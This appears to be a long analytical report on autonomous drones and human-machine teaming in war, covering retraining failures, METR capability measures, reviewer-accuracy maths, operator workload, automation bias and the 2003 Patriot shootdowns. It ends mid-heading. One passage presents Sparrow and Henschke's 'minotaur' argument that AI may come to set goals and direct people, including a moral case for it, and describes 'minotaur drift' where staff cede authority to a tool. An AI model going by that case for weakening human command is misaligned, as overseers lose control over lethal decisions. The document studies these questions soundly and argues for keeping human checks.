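
This weakens a comparison that West and colleagues make with electronic warfare aircraft, whose crews already receive new libraries of enemy radar signals in or near the combat zone. The comparison shows that armed forces can authorise and distribute updates quickly. But adding a signal to a library leaves the other entries largely unchanged, so this update is easier to check than a retrained model.

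Self-driving cars showed a "seesaw effect" when they swerved into more crashes after training on crash data. In University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), Henry Liu, who directs the university's test facility for automated vehicles, adds that the new failure may appear only some time after the retraining. It may be another aspect of the original fault or something entirely new.

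Crash data has several weaknesses as training data. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety* (2025) notes that recordings of collisions often contain no example of a successful escape. They differ from ordinary driving data in other ways too, and mixing the two in the wrong proportions can make a model worse. A model trained mostly on crashes may learn which situations are dangerous but not how sharply to turn, which could explain the swerving.

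Liu's team therefore added near misses, in which the car got through a dangerous situation without crashing. In simulated tests these occur a thousand times more often than crashes. Training on both improved the car's safety performance by 90 percent in tests at the facility, although the university's account leaves out how the team measured safety. The drone company's nearest equivalent would be images in which the detector only just found a camouflaged vehicle. The company should send these to the developers along with the misses.

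A repair can also become a disadvantage when conditions change. Suppose 20 percent of enemy lorries have painted stripes, and the detector finds 10 percent of those and 90 percent of the plain ones, or 74 percent overall. After retraining, it finds 80 percent of both, a clear improvement. If the enemy then stops painting stripes, the retrained detector still finds 80 percent, but the old one would have found 90. The company should keep the old version, test both on recent images and be able to switch back.

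### What became of the 2015 exception

Scharre claimed that machines are brittle, but made an exception for "major advances in novel computing methods" such as neural networks. That advance has since happened, and neural networks now steer cheap attack drones. Much larger networks form general-purpose models such as Claude, which can write software, answer scientific questions and analyse images.

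METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress using a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model is predicted to complete with a given probability. METR calculates it from more than a hundred varied software tasks, and in its original measurements the horizon doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

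A single model can attempt all these tasks from written instructions, without being retrained for each one. Scharre's statement that machines lacked general intelligence that was "flexible across a range of situations" is no longer true for much of the work that people do on computers.

Progress has been less even on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But METR rates newer models as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

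One reason for the difference is that developers can train a model by trial and error most easily when a computer can check the answer. A computer can check a program by running tests on it, but a drone unit may wait hours to learn whether it hit a working tank or a decoy, and sometimes never finds out.

Progress has also been slower in driving, which is closer to what a drone does. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons in software, mathematics and scientific questions were doubling every two to six months, while the comparable measure for Tesla's self-driving software was doubling about every 20 months. At that pace, the measure grows about 1.5-fold in a year, whereas one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. The Tesla estimate is from 2025 and is based on a different method, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

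### From a general model to a weapon

A weapon also has to be far more reliable than a model that succeeds half the time. METR's 2025 comparison described the chance of success on a task of length $t$ with a curve of this form, where $h$ is the 50 percent horizon:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\log_2(h/t)}}$$

The number $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and it averaged about 0.6 on METR's software tasks. With that value, a model with an illustrative 50 percent horizon of 24 hours would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 4.8 hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 7 minutes. The 7-minute figure is a rough extrapolation, and none of METR's tasks involved an enemy. But the example shows why a very long 50 percent horizon is weak evidence that a model can make decisions that have to be right nearly every time.

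AI systems also tend to perform worse in real work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that, at 80 percent success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's. This internal work is messier than a benchmark but much more orderly than a road under attack.

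The model must also run on the drone's small processor and respond in well under the company's 45 seconds. A general-purpose model in a data centre can spend minutes on a problem, but the company cannot reach it through a jammed link, and the drone cannot run it.

Researchers are trying to close this gap with models that combine vision and language. Such a model takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "find armoured vehicles, but ignore any that have lost their turret". In principle, a crew could change the drone's task by typing a new sentence, without collecting images or retraining the model. The crew could then make some adaptations themselves in minutes, instead of waiting weeks for the developers.

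Steckler notes that decisions that depend on context, such as telling a wreck from a working vehicle, require more advanced models than the detectors drones usually carry. As of August 2026, models that combine vision and language were still mostly at the demonstration stage and ran too slowly on drones for combat. If a model takes five seconds to produce a result, a drone flying at 100 km/h travels about 139 metres before it can act. Faster processors should reduce the delay. Drones on both sides in Ukraine already use Nvidia's Jetson computers.

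A slow model could still be useful for decisions that can wait. During the 20-minute flight to the road, for example, it might compare two routes while a small, fast detector checks for obstacles. The company might lose a drone if there were a mistake at this stage, but the pilot would still choose the target.

For now, general-purpose models can probably best help the company adapt when used on the ground. Updating a detector is largely software work, which these models do well. They can sort footage, suggest labels and write the programs that retrain the detector. It is less certain that they can help decide what the new version must be able to do. A model might produce a thousand test images of striped lorries and leave out the plain ones, so an experienced operator should still choose what goes into the test.

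## Deciding whether people and machines do better together

The company's function table divides work between people and machines. This fits Scharre's claim that teams of people and machines would probably make the most capable force. But a person who checks a machine's work can make it worse, so the commander needs to know what her reviewers are supposed to add and how often they add it.

### What a person is supposed to add

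A person can add context. A detector may correctly label a vehicle as armoured, while the person at the screen knows that both sides agreed a truce that morning to collect the wounded. A person may also sense that something is wrong overall, even when each reading looks plausible. And a person can make an exception that the people who wrote a rule did not foresee, and answer for it afterwards. For instance, a company's orders might allow an attack on any armoured vehicle on the road, but the next one could have stretchers on its roof.

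In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when satellites reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar had detected nothing. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

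The case shows that human judgement can prevent a catastrophe, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens. Petrov later described his decision as at best a 50-50 guess. People remember him because he was right and the stakes were enormous. Nobody knows how many other officers would have done the same, or how often an officer who dismisses a warning is wrong.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a decision that went the other way. In August 2009 his US Army Ranger platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

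Ramos concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. On a city street, a soldier has to work out whether a child crouching by the road is playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos does not think more data or computing power will give a machine that ability. He would have welcomed software that combined the reports and pointed out contradictions, and he thinks it might have changed the outcome.

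His own case fits that conclusion poorly, since human judgement failed even with elite soldiers, air support and good communications. Having a person in charge did mean that somebody took responsibility, because Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision had been his. That matters for discipline and the law, but it did not protect the two Rangers.

The two officers also had different information. Petrov had a second source, the radar, that contradicted the first. Ramos's sources all agreed, perhaps partly because the intercepts had led everyone to expect an enemy nearby. A person is more likely to notice a misreading when other information contradicts it. The company's reviewer will therefore probably catch more errors if he has information that the detector lacks, such as a scout's report or the view from a second drone.

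A fair test compares the machine with the person who would actually do the task, with both working in the conditions they would face. On this road, that person is whoever is on shift at four in the morning, with a broken picture and 45 seconds to act. Human analysts beat the Maven targeting software in tests, but a tired drone crew might not.

### When a reviewer improves on the machine

Suppose, for illustration, that a machine answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is armoured, and is right 90 percent of the time. A reviewer checks each answer and overturns half of the wrong ones. Whether this improves accuracy depends on how often he also overturns correct answers.

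The machine gets 90 out of 100 answers right, and the reviewer corrects 5 of the 10 wrong ones. If he also overturns 10 percent of the correct answers, or 9, the pair gets 86 right, which is worse than the machine alone. If he overturns only 2 percent, or about 2, the pair gets about 93 right.

Let $a$ be the machine's accuracy, $c$ the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and $w$ the share of its correct answers that he overturns. The pair's accuracy is

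$$a(1-w)+(1-a)\,c$$

This is higher than $a$ when the reviewer corrects more answers than he spoils:

$$(1-a)\,c>a\,w,\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{c}{w}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

A reviewer improves on the machine's accuracy only if more than half of the reviewer's interventions are correct. If the machine is right 90 percent of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. A reviewer who spoils 9 right answers and corrects 5 wrong ones is right in only 36 percent of the 14 interventions. The commander can estimate this share by recording each intervention and checking afterwards who was right.

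| Machine's accuracy | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to overturn a wrong answer than a right one | Correct answers he can overturn before the pair does worse, if he catches half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

The same reviewer can therefore improve on a mediocre detector's results but make a good one's worse. If he always follows his own opinion, he gains nothing from the machine. Suppose he is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the machine is. He then catches 80 percent of its errors and overturns 20 percent of its correct answers, so the pair is right 80 percent of the time, as he would be alone. For the pair to be right more often than either the reviewer or the machine alone, he has to know when to defer to the machine.

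Accuracy counts all errors equally, which the company can't do. Suppose all 100 answers were "armoured vehicle" and, without a reviewer, the company would attack all 100 vehicles. The reviewer who reduced accuracy to 86 percent would spare 5 of the 10 civilian vehicles and let 9 armoured ones escape. The review is worthwhile if hitting a civilian vehicle is more than 1.8 times as bad as letting an armoured one escape (9 divided by 5), and most commanders would consider it far worse. Human review of attacks can therefore be justified even when it makes the pair less accurate.

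But an improvement may still be too small. In the earlier snow search example, the detector raised 6 correct alerts and 148.5 false ones. A reviewer who dismissed half the false alerts and a tenth of the correct ones would raise the share of correct alerts from 4 percent to only 7 percent. For half the remaining alerts to be correct, the reviewer would have to dismiss about 96 percent of the false ones.

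Delay can also make the pair score lower than the machine alone. If one vehicle in ten reaches the trees before the reviewer answers, and a late answer counts as wrong, the pair's score falls from 93 percent to 84 percent.

The reviewer's catch rate can also change, because the machine's answer can influence his own. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from roughly 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when a supposed AI gave them a wrong suggestion. The commander should therefore measure how many errors her reviewers catch while working with the machine, because they may catch far fewer than they do without it.

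### How people stopped helping in chess

The human-computer chess teams on which Scharre modelled his argument went through the same change as the reviewer in the table. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, promoted such teams after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. People called them "centaurs", after the mythical half-human, half-horse creature. For some years, they beat both people and programs playing alone.

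They could do so because the partners made different mistakes. Programs calculated short sequences of moves far better than any person, but they often misjudged slow plans whose benefits came later than they could calculate. A player could tell the program which plans to examine and reject a move that looked good only in the short run. Skill at using the program mattered too. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters.

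Chess programs then improved until people had almost nothing left to correct. In *AI* (2023), a U.S. Army War College podcast discussion, Scharre said that people no longer add value in chess and that "the human just gets in the way". He also described Kasparov's newer idea that a person should act as a shepherd, choosing the right AI system for each job and leaving it to work. The company's commander does something similar when she chooses between a cable drone and one with onboard guidance.

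War differs from chess in ways that should keep people useful for longer. Both chess players see the whole board, the rules never change and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A chess program can also practise millions of times under exactly the rules it will face. On a road in a war zone, vehicles hide, civilians drive between them, the enemy can add plywood decoy tanks, and a political decision can change the aim overnight.

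War also mixes competition with cooperation. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, points out that the AI systems that mastered chess, Go and poker assume pure competition, with little or no teamwork. A drone has to work with its crew and neighbouring units, follow a commander's intent and outwit an enemy. The article warns that a machine built to decide alone may mistake an enemy's deliberate move for chance and so fail to counter it.

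None of these differences guarantees that people will add something. Poker programs, for example, already cope with hidden cards. The differences matter much less for some functions than for others. Steering a drone over its last 500 metres is a narrow problem with a clear measure of success, and a person who interferes may well make the result worse. Deciding whether to attack on a road with civilian traffic is much less like a game.

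### What the experiments found

Researchers have tested human-AI teams on many tasks outside chess. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together.

To compare results across different tasks, the study used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A positive number means that the team did better.

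| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of person or AI | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but the two together usually did worse than the better one alone. The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant.

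Two tasks in one study illustrate why it matters whether people or the AI are better at the task alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the team 69 percent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the team 90 percent. The people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 bird pictures. With the hotel reviews, they changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this directly.

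Identifying vehicles is a decision between fixed options, the type of task where teams did worst. The result for the company therefore probably depends on whether its reviewers are better than its detector. The analysts outscored Maven, just as the people looking at birds outscored the machine. If the detector becomes better than the reviewers, the same arrangement could start to reduce accuracy.

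Later work mostly supports the 2024 result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023, which raised the possibility that teams were getting better. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the loss again in *AutoAnalysis*, a larger analysis of newer systems that covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.35.

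The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not measure the AI alone. It shrinks to 0.20 when unusual experiments are left out. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers, and the human checks covered only 30 papers at each stage. Agreement with the earlier, conventional analysis makes a serious error less likely.

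These averages do not settle the matter for the company, because "the better of person or AI" is something that researchers can identify after an experiment and a commander often cannot know beforehand. Suppose that clear air and snow are equally common, and that accuracy is as follows (again, illustrative figures):

| | Clear air | Snow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
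| Person alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Team | 88% | 78% | 83% |

The team does worse than the better partner in each kind of weather, but it has the best average. The commander could raise that average to 87.5 percent by switching between the person and the machine, if she could always tell when the machine was unreliable. When she cannot tell, for example because the enemy has changed his camouflage, a team is useful as insurance. But people do not always provide that insurance. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study of three difficult tasks in which teams failed to beat the AI alone, even on examples unlike its training data.

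The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that neither partner can do alone. It therefore did not cover the clearest success of human-machine teaming in Ukraine, terminal guidance under jamming, which needs the pilot to choose the target and the drone to steer.

Dividing the work may also be better than having a person check all of it. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each partner in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, which could easily be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that teams with some division of labour did better than other teams, but this is only a correlation, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. It gives the company a modest reason to let the machine search and steer while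 reviewers concentrate on a few difficult images.

### The military evidence

Armed forces have published few results that compare people, machines and human-machine teams. The most quoted figure comes from Task Force ODIN, whose drones worked with Apache attack helicopters in Iraq from 2006. The commander of the aviation brigade there told Steckler that teaming raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent, which would mean that failures fell by up to three quarters.

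Steckler's *Army Aviation’s Wasted Decade* (2026) defines success as killing the enemy without American casualties. The figures are a commander's recollection of his own unit some 20 years later, and Steckler does not say how many missions they cover. If there were 20 missions of each kind, the percentages would mean 16 successes against 19, and chance could easily produce that difference. The phrase "as much as" also suggests the best result rather than the average.

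Even an accurate figure would be weak evidence about combining human and machine judgement, because a team of drones and helicopters has more aircraft and sensors than either alone, and people made the decisions on both sides. An Army aviation official described the approach in 2009 as ordinary scouting, except that "your scout is unmanned", according to Shephard Media's *US Army discovers new applications for manned / unmanned teaming*.

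The Army's later attempt to pair Apaches with Shadow drones shows how much teaming depends on practical details. The Shadow took too long to launch, could not fly in winds that Apaches handled routinely, and was so loud that people compared it to a flying lawnmower. Badly placed antennas gave the busy helicopter crews another reason to ignore it. Steckler's squadron got Apache and Shadow crews through the Army's highest level of gunnery training together, but only in exercises arranged around the drone's limits.

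The US Air Force has produced more specific figures with a series of planning experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the first experiment, according to Executive Gov, battle managers began by working through a combat scenario with their existing tools, which provided a baseline for measuring the effect of teaming.

In the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Air University reports that the tools were about as accurate as people, and that changing one algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. But checking 6,000 solutions at 10 seconds each would take one person almost 17 hours, so the software would also have to choose which ones people saw.

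In the third experiment, in September 2025, six companies and an Air Force team brought AI tools to plan courses of action. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain tackled the same kinds of problem as the tools, from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled ship. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account, people took about 19 minutes and 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were valid.

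Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) provides important qualifications from Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment:

- The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but the makers of the best tool had converted all the tables and text into a form it could use.
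- Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out, and none of the tools was ready for operational use.

Stress and unfamiliar problems are common in war, so they do not in themselves make the comparison unfair, but carefully prepared data is much less common there. Comparing the best of several tools with typical human performance also favours the machines. If seven equally good tools each produced 20 plans, and every plan had an 80 percent chance of being valid, the best tool would score about 91 percent on average by chance alone. This effect could explain part of the gap between 48 and 97 percent, but not all of it.

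A larger problem is that the published figures compare people with machines but don't measure how well they do together. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and gave operators a good starting point. This is encouraging because planning resembles the creative tasks in which teams did better in the 2024 analysis. But the figures don't show whether Nguyen and her colleagues improved the best tool's plans or made them worse.

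The 2026 experiments have not yet shown whether people and machines do better together. After a larger event in May, Ohlund told reporters that decisions had again become much faster, but Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reported in July that analysis of the data was still under way. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, describes a later exercise in which a Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. The laboratory's lead for the exercise said a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental capacity. A lighter workload is useful but does not show that the plans are better.

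### Centaurs or minotaurs

If machines are becoming better planners than people, people may not stay in charge of the team. Sparrow and Henschke (2023) argue in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* that in many future teams the AI will choose targets and set goals, while people do the physical work. They compare these teams to a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body.

They start by observing that AI has advanced faster than robotics. Machines can already combine reports from drones, satellites and radio intercepts to rank targets, but they still struggle to clear a building or load a gun in the mud. Civilian firms have divided work accordingly. Amazon's warehouse workers follow software instructions on what to fetch and where to find it, and many lorry drivers follow routes generated by an algorithm.

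Sparrow and Henschke expect war to push armies in the same direction. As fighting speeds up, people have less time to question a machine's advice, and as the advice improves, ignoring it puts their comrades at risk. The advice then becomes an order in practice, even if the rules still describe the machine as an assistant. They suspect this has already happened with some guns that shoot down rockets, where a person formally approves each shot but will rarely overrule the system.

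They also see a moral case for minotaurs. If an AI commander would prevent soldiers from shooting their own side, as Ramos's platoon did, or would win a just war with fewer deaths, refusing to use it would leave more people dead or injured. But they also feel that something is wrong with giving a machine authority to send people to their deaths. They find this intuition hard to defend, because human commanders also risk soldiers' lives for larger purposes.

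Scharre replied in the War College podcast that the minotaur is a good warning, because it is presumably not what people want. He would give some tasks to whichever performs better, a person or a machine, but thinks others may need to stay with people because machines should not do them, however capable they become. He regards decisions about the use of force as the essence of the military profession. He also argued that societies can choose how to use a technology, citing how differently China and the United States use facial recognition.

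This is a better answer to the question of what armed forces should do than to Sparrow and Henschke's prediction. An army that wants to keep people in charge may still hand command to AI if an enemy's AI commanders keep winning, and Scharre acknowledged that a country that fights less effectively could lose everything. Sparrow added that returning to human command would be difficult, because generals who no longer command in real wars would lose the skill. But both sides' predictions depend on AI command working against an enemy who hides and deceives, and the DASH experiments tested only a small part of that.

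Tired or hurried staff can also reach the same result less deliberately, by gradually handing authority to a tool they were supposed to oversee. Barry and Wilcox of the US Army War College, writing for Modern War Institute, call this "minotaur drift". They would let machines direct people in operations and tactics only where leaders have deliberately chosen this, and not at all in strategy.

Sparrow and Henschke admit that their contrast is overdrawn, and that the same force can look like a centaur or a minotaur depending on where one draws its boundary. Suppose the company's software ranks the alerts, assigns a drone to each and directs the crews to their next location. The company is then a minotaur to a driver, but it may still look like a centaur to the commander, who chose the software and sets its priorities.

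She can check by recording how often she or her crews change the software's plans, and whether the changes improve them. If nobody changes anything for a week, the software is in effect running that part of the company. She might accept this for routes, where a bad instruction usually loses a drone or an hour. But she has good reason to keep a person who can refuse an attack, even if that person sometimes lets a tank escape.

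## Supervising machines and keeping human checks effective

An operator can refuse a bad attack only if he notices it in time, and every extra drone he watches makes him less likely to notice. The company's commander has to decide how many drones to give each operator before she can count on her operators as a check.

### How many drones one person can supervise

The usual estimate of how many drones one operator can supervise is called *fan-out*. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich set it out in 2003 using two times. *Neglect time* is how long a drone can work acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* is how long the operator needs to deal with it when it needs attention, including the seconds it takes to work out what is going on.

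$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}}+1$$

Suppose a drone can search for 8 minutes by itself and then needs 2 minutes of the operator's time. During those 8 minutes he can attend to four other drones, so he can supervise five. Under jamming, a drone might need help after only 3 minutes and take 3 minutes to sort out, which reduces the fan-out, the number of drones he can supervise, to two. Twenty drones that need four operators on a quiet day would then need ten. All figures for the company are illustrative.

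In three pilot trials reported in *FleetScape* (2026), people supervising inspection drones took about 5 seconds to send a recharged drone back up, 38 to fly one by hand after a collision warning or loss of satellite positioning, and 51 to replan a route. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and roughly half of those interactions were the short take-offs. These figures imply that one person can supervise 9 to 12 drones. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an older simulated search in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. Olsen and Wood, who ran the simulation, expected the number to depend heavily on the task.

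Fan-out is an upper limit because it assumes that the drones need help one after another. Under that assumption, with five drones on the quiet day, the operator would always be busy and no drone would wait. If the drones need help at random moments, and both times are exponentially distributed with the same averages, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about two and a half minutes, by which time a vehicle visible for 45 seconds would be gone.

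Such queues can form even when the average workload is low. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person helping ten laboratory robots would be busy 9 to 31 percent of the time, depending on the task, but notes that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long they can wait. Jamming makes simultaneous alerts much more likely, since it can hit every drone in an area at once. If five drones lose their links together and one operator needs 3 minutes to deal with each, the last drone waits 12 minutes for attention.

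The formula also treats all interactions alike, although deciding whether to kill someone needs far more care than relaunching a drone. The commander can use fan-out to staff the search, but she should have enough people making attack decisions to handle the busiest minute she expects.

### One person and a hundred robots

One person can supervise far more machines if the machines seldom need help. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the final field exercise of OFFSET, a DARPA programme on robot swarms for urban combat. One swarm commander directed ground robots and small aircraft at a US Army urban training site. An algorithm estimated the commander's overall workload from five components. The estimate often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

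In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams said that these peaks lasted three to five minutes. They typically came in stressful conditions, such as winds of 29 miles an hour. When asked afterwards, the swarm commander never reported being unable to continue.

The robots' own abilities made this possible. The swarm commander chose from prepared "plays", as a quarterback does in American football, adjusted them and sent them to many vehicles at once instead of steering each one. Drones with low batteries requested replacements and flew home by themselves. In fan-out terms, the designers had lengthened the neglect time and made each interaction cover many robots.

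The result is encouraging for moving a swarm around but much less so for approving attacks. A peak of three to five minutes may be too short to exhaust anyone, but it covers at least four of the company's 45-second windows. Mission completion is also a coarse measure, because an operator can complete a mission and still miss several things that mattered. A swarm with one supervisor can still need other staff. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team with five roles, in which the swarm commander set the objectives, an operator turned them into tactics, and others looked after the machines.

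Newer work tests how operators cope when the number of drones changes, as it will when the enemy shoots some down. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort. Small changes in number barely affected accuracy, but after a small decrease people often found the task harder than if the number had stayed the same. When the number changed by eight, accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases.

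Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software can spot a missing dot, so the company can learn little about decisions from the study. But it does give the commander a reason not to hand an operator eight of a neighbour's drones in the middle of an attack. Hunt and colleagues also consider a universal limit on swarm size impractical, because the right limit varies so much with the task, the controls and the drones' behaviour.

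### Why people take over badly

An operator who supervises several drones spends most of his time not flying any of them. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this makes him a poor emergency pilot. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate. They leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails, which people do badly for three reasons:

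- *Attention fades.* Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens.
- *Skill decays.* An expert who no longer does the work by hand gradually becomes a beginner again.
- *Control returns at the hardest moment.* The machine copes with the ordinary cases, so the operator gets it back when something unusual has happened and he has no recent feel for what it was doing.

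Better automation can make all three worse, because operators get less practice as failures become rarer. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training.

Engineers call the result the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) attributes it to a lack of engagement, awareness and trust. The name is slightly confusing because the person may still be on the loop, with every legal and technical power to intervene, but not be ready to do so.

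Suppose smoke hides the target and the company's guidance module hands control back to the pilot 10 seconds before impact. At 100 km/h, the drone is then about 280 metres from the target. If the pilot was watching four other drones and needs 8 seconds to understand the situation, only 2 seconds are left to act, with the drone about 55 metres away.

Driverless taxis mostly avoid this problem because they do not rely on a remote person to take the wheel. Waymo's remote operators only advise the car, which keeps driving itself. The car can usually stop and wait for an answer, so the operator has to understand one question rather than regain control of a moving vehicle.

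The company can copy part of this by having the drone turn away if the pilot does not confirm a weak lock. He has to agree to the default action before launch because jamming stops him from confirming the lock, and a drone that circles while it waits drains its battery and is easier to hit.

### Automation bias

An operator who is awake, skilled and able to act in time can still be wrong because he trusts the machine too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. For example, a reviewer might approve an attack on a bus because the screen labels it an armoured vehicle, or overlook a tank because the software raised no alert.

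In "Bending the Automation Bias Curve" (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. After their first answer, some saw a suggestion supposedly from a human analyst or an AI and could then change their answer.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

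The participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a drone unit. Horowitz and Kahn also did not randomly assign participants' level of AI knowledge. Still, the pattern suggests that a half-day introduction could make new operators more trusting without improving their judgement.

Thom Hawkins, who manages AI projects for the US Army, points out in an article for the Modern War Institute that soldiers may also make the opposite mistake and reject a system they don't understand, which wastes the money spent on it. He adds that armed forces rarely pair a system with someone expert enough to audit its output, and that shorter decision times make it harder for a commander to follow the system's logic.

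### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air defence system is the best-documented military example. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Scharre notes in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that humans were "in the loop" both times.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not respond to the battery's electronic request for identification. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They believed a missile was heading for them and fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, who were aboard the Tornado.

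The British inquiry, published in 2004, found a chain of causes:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered missiles from around the world and not just those that Iraq might have.
- The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed.
- The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not compare the track with the wider air picture.
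- The crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and not on spotting false alarms.

On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready in case the unit had to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, without the crew deciding to fire or realising that it would.

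A US Defense Science Board task force reviewed both cases in 2005 and blamed unreliable electronic identification, poor links between air defence units, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews had learned to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Even if the software had mistaken only one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, nearly half of its missile alerts would have been false. When targets are rare, false alerts swamp the company's reviewers for the same reason.

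After trusting the Patriot too much, the US military came to trust it too little. A US F-16 pilot had already fired on a Patriot radar that was tracking him. After the second shootdown, according to CNAS, the military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion.

### Less time for each target

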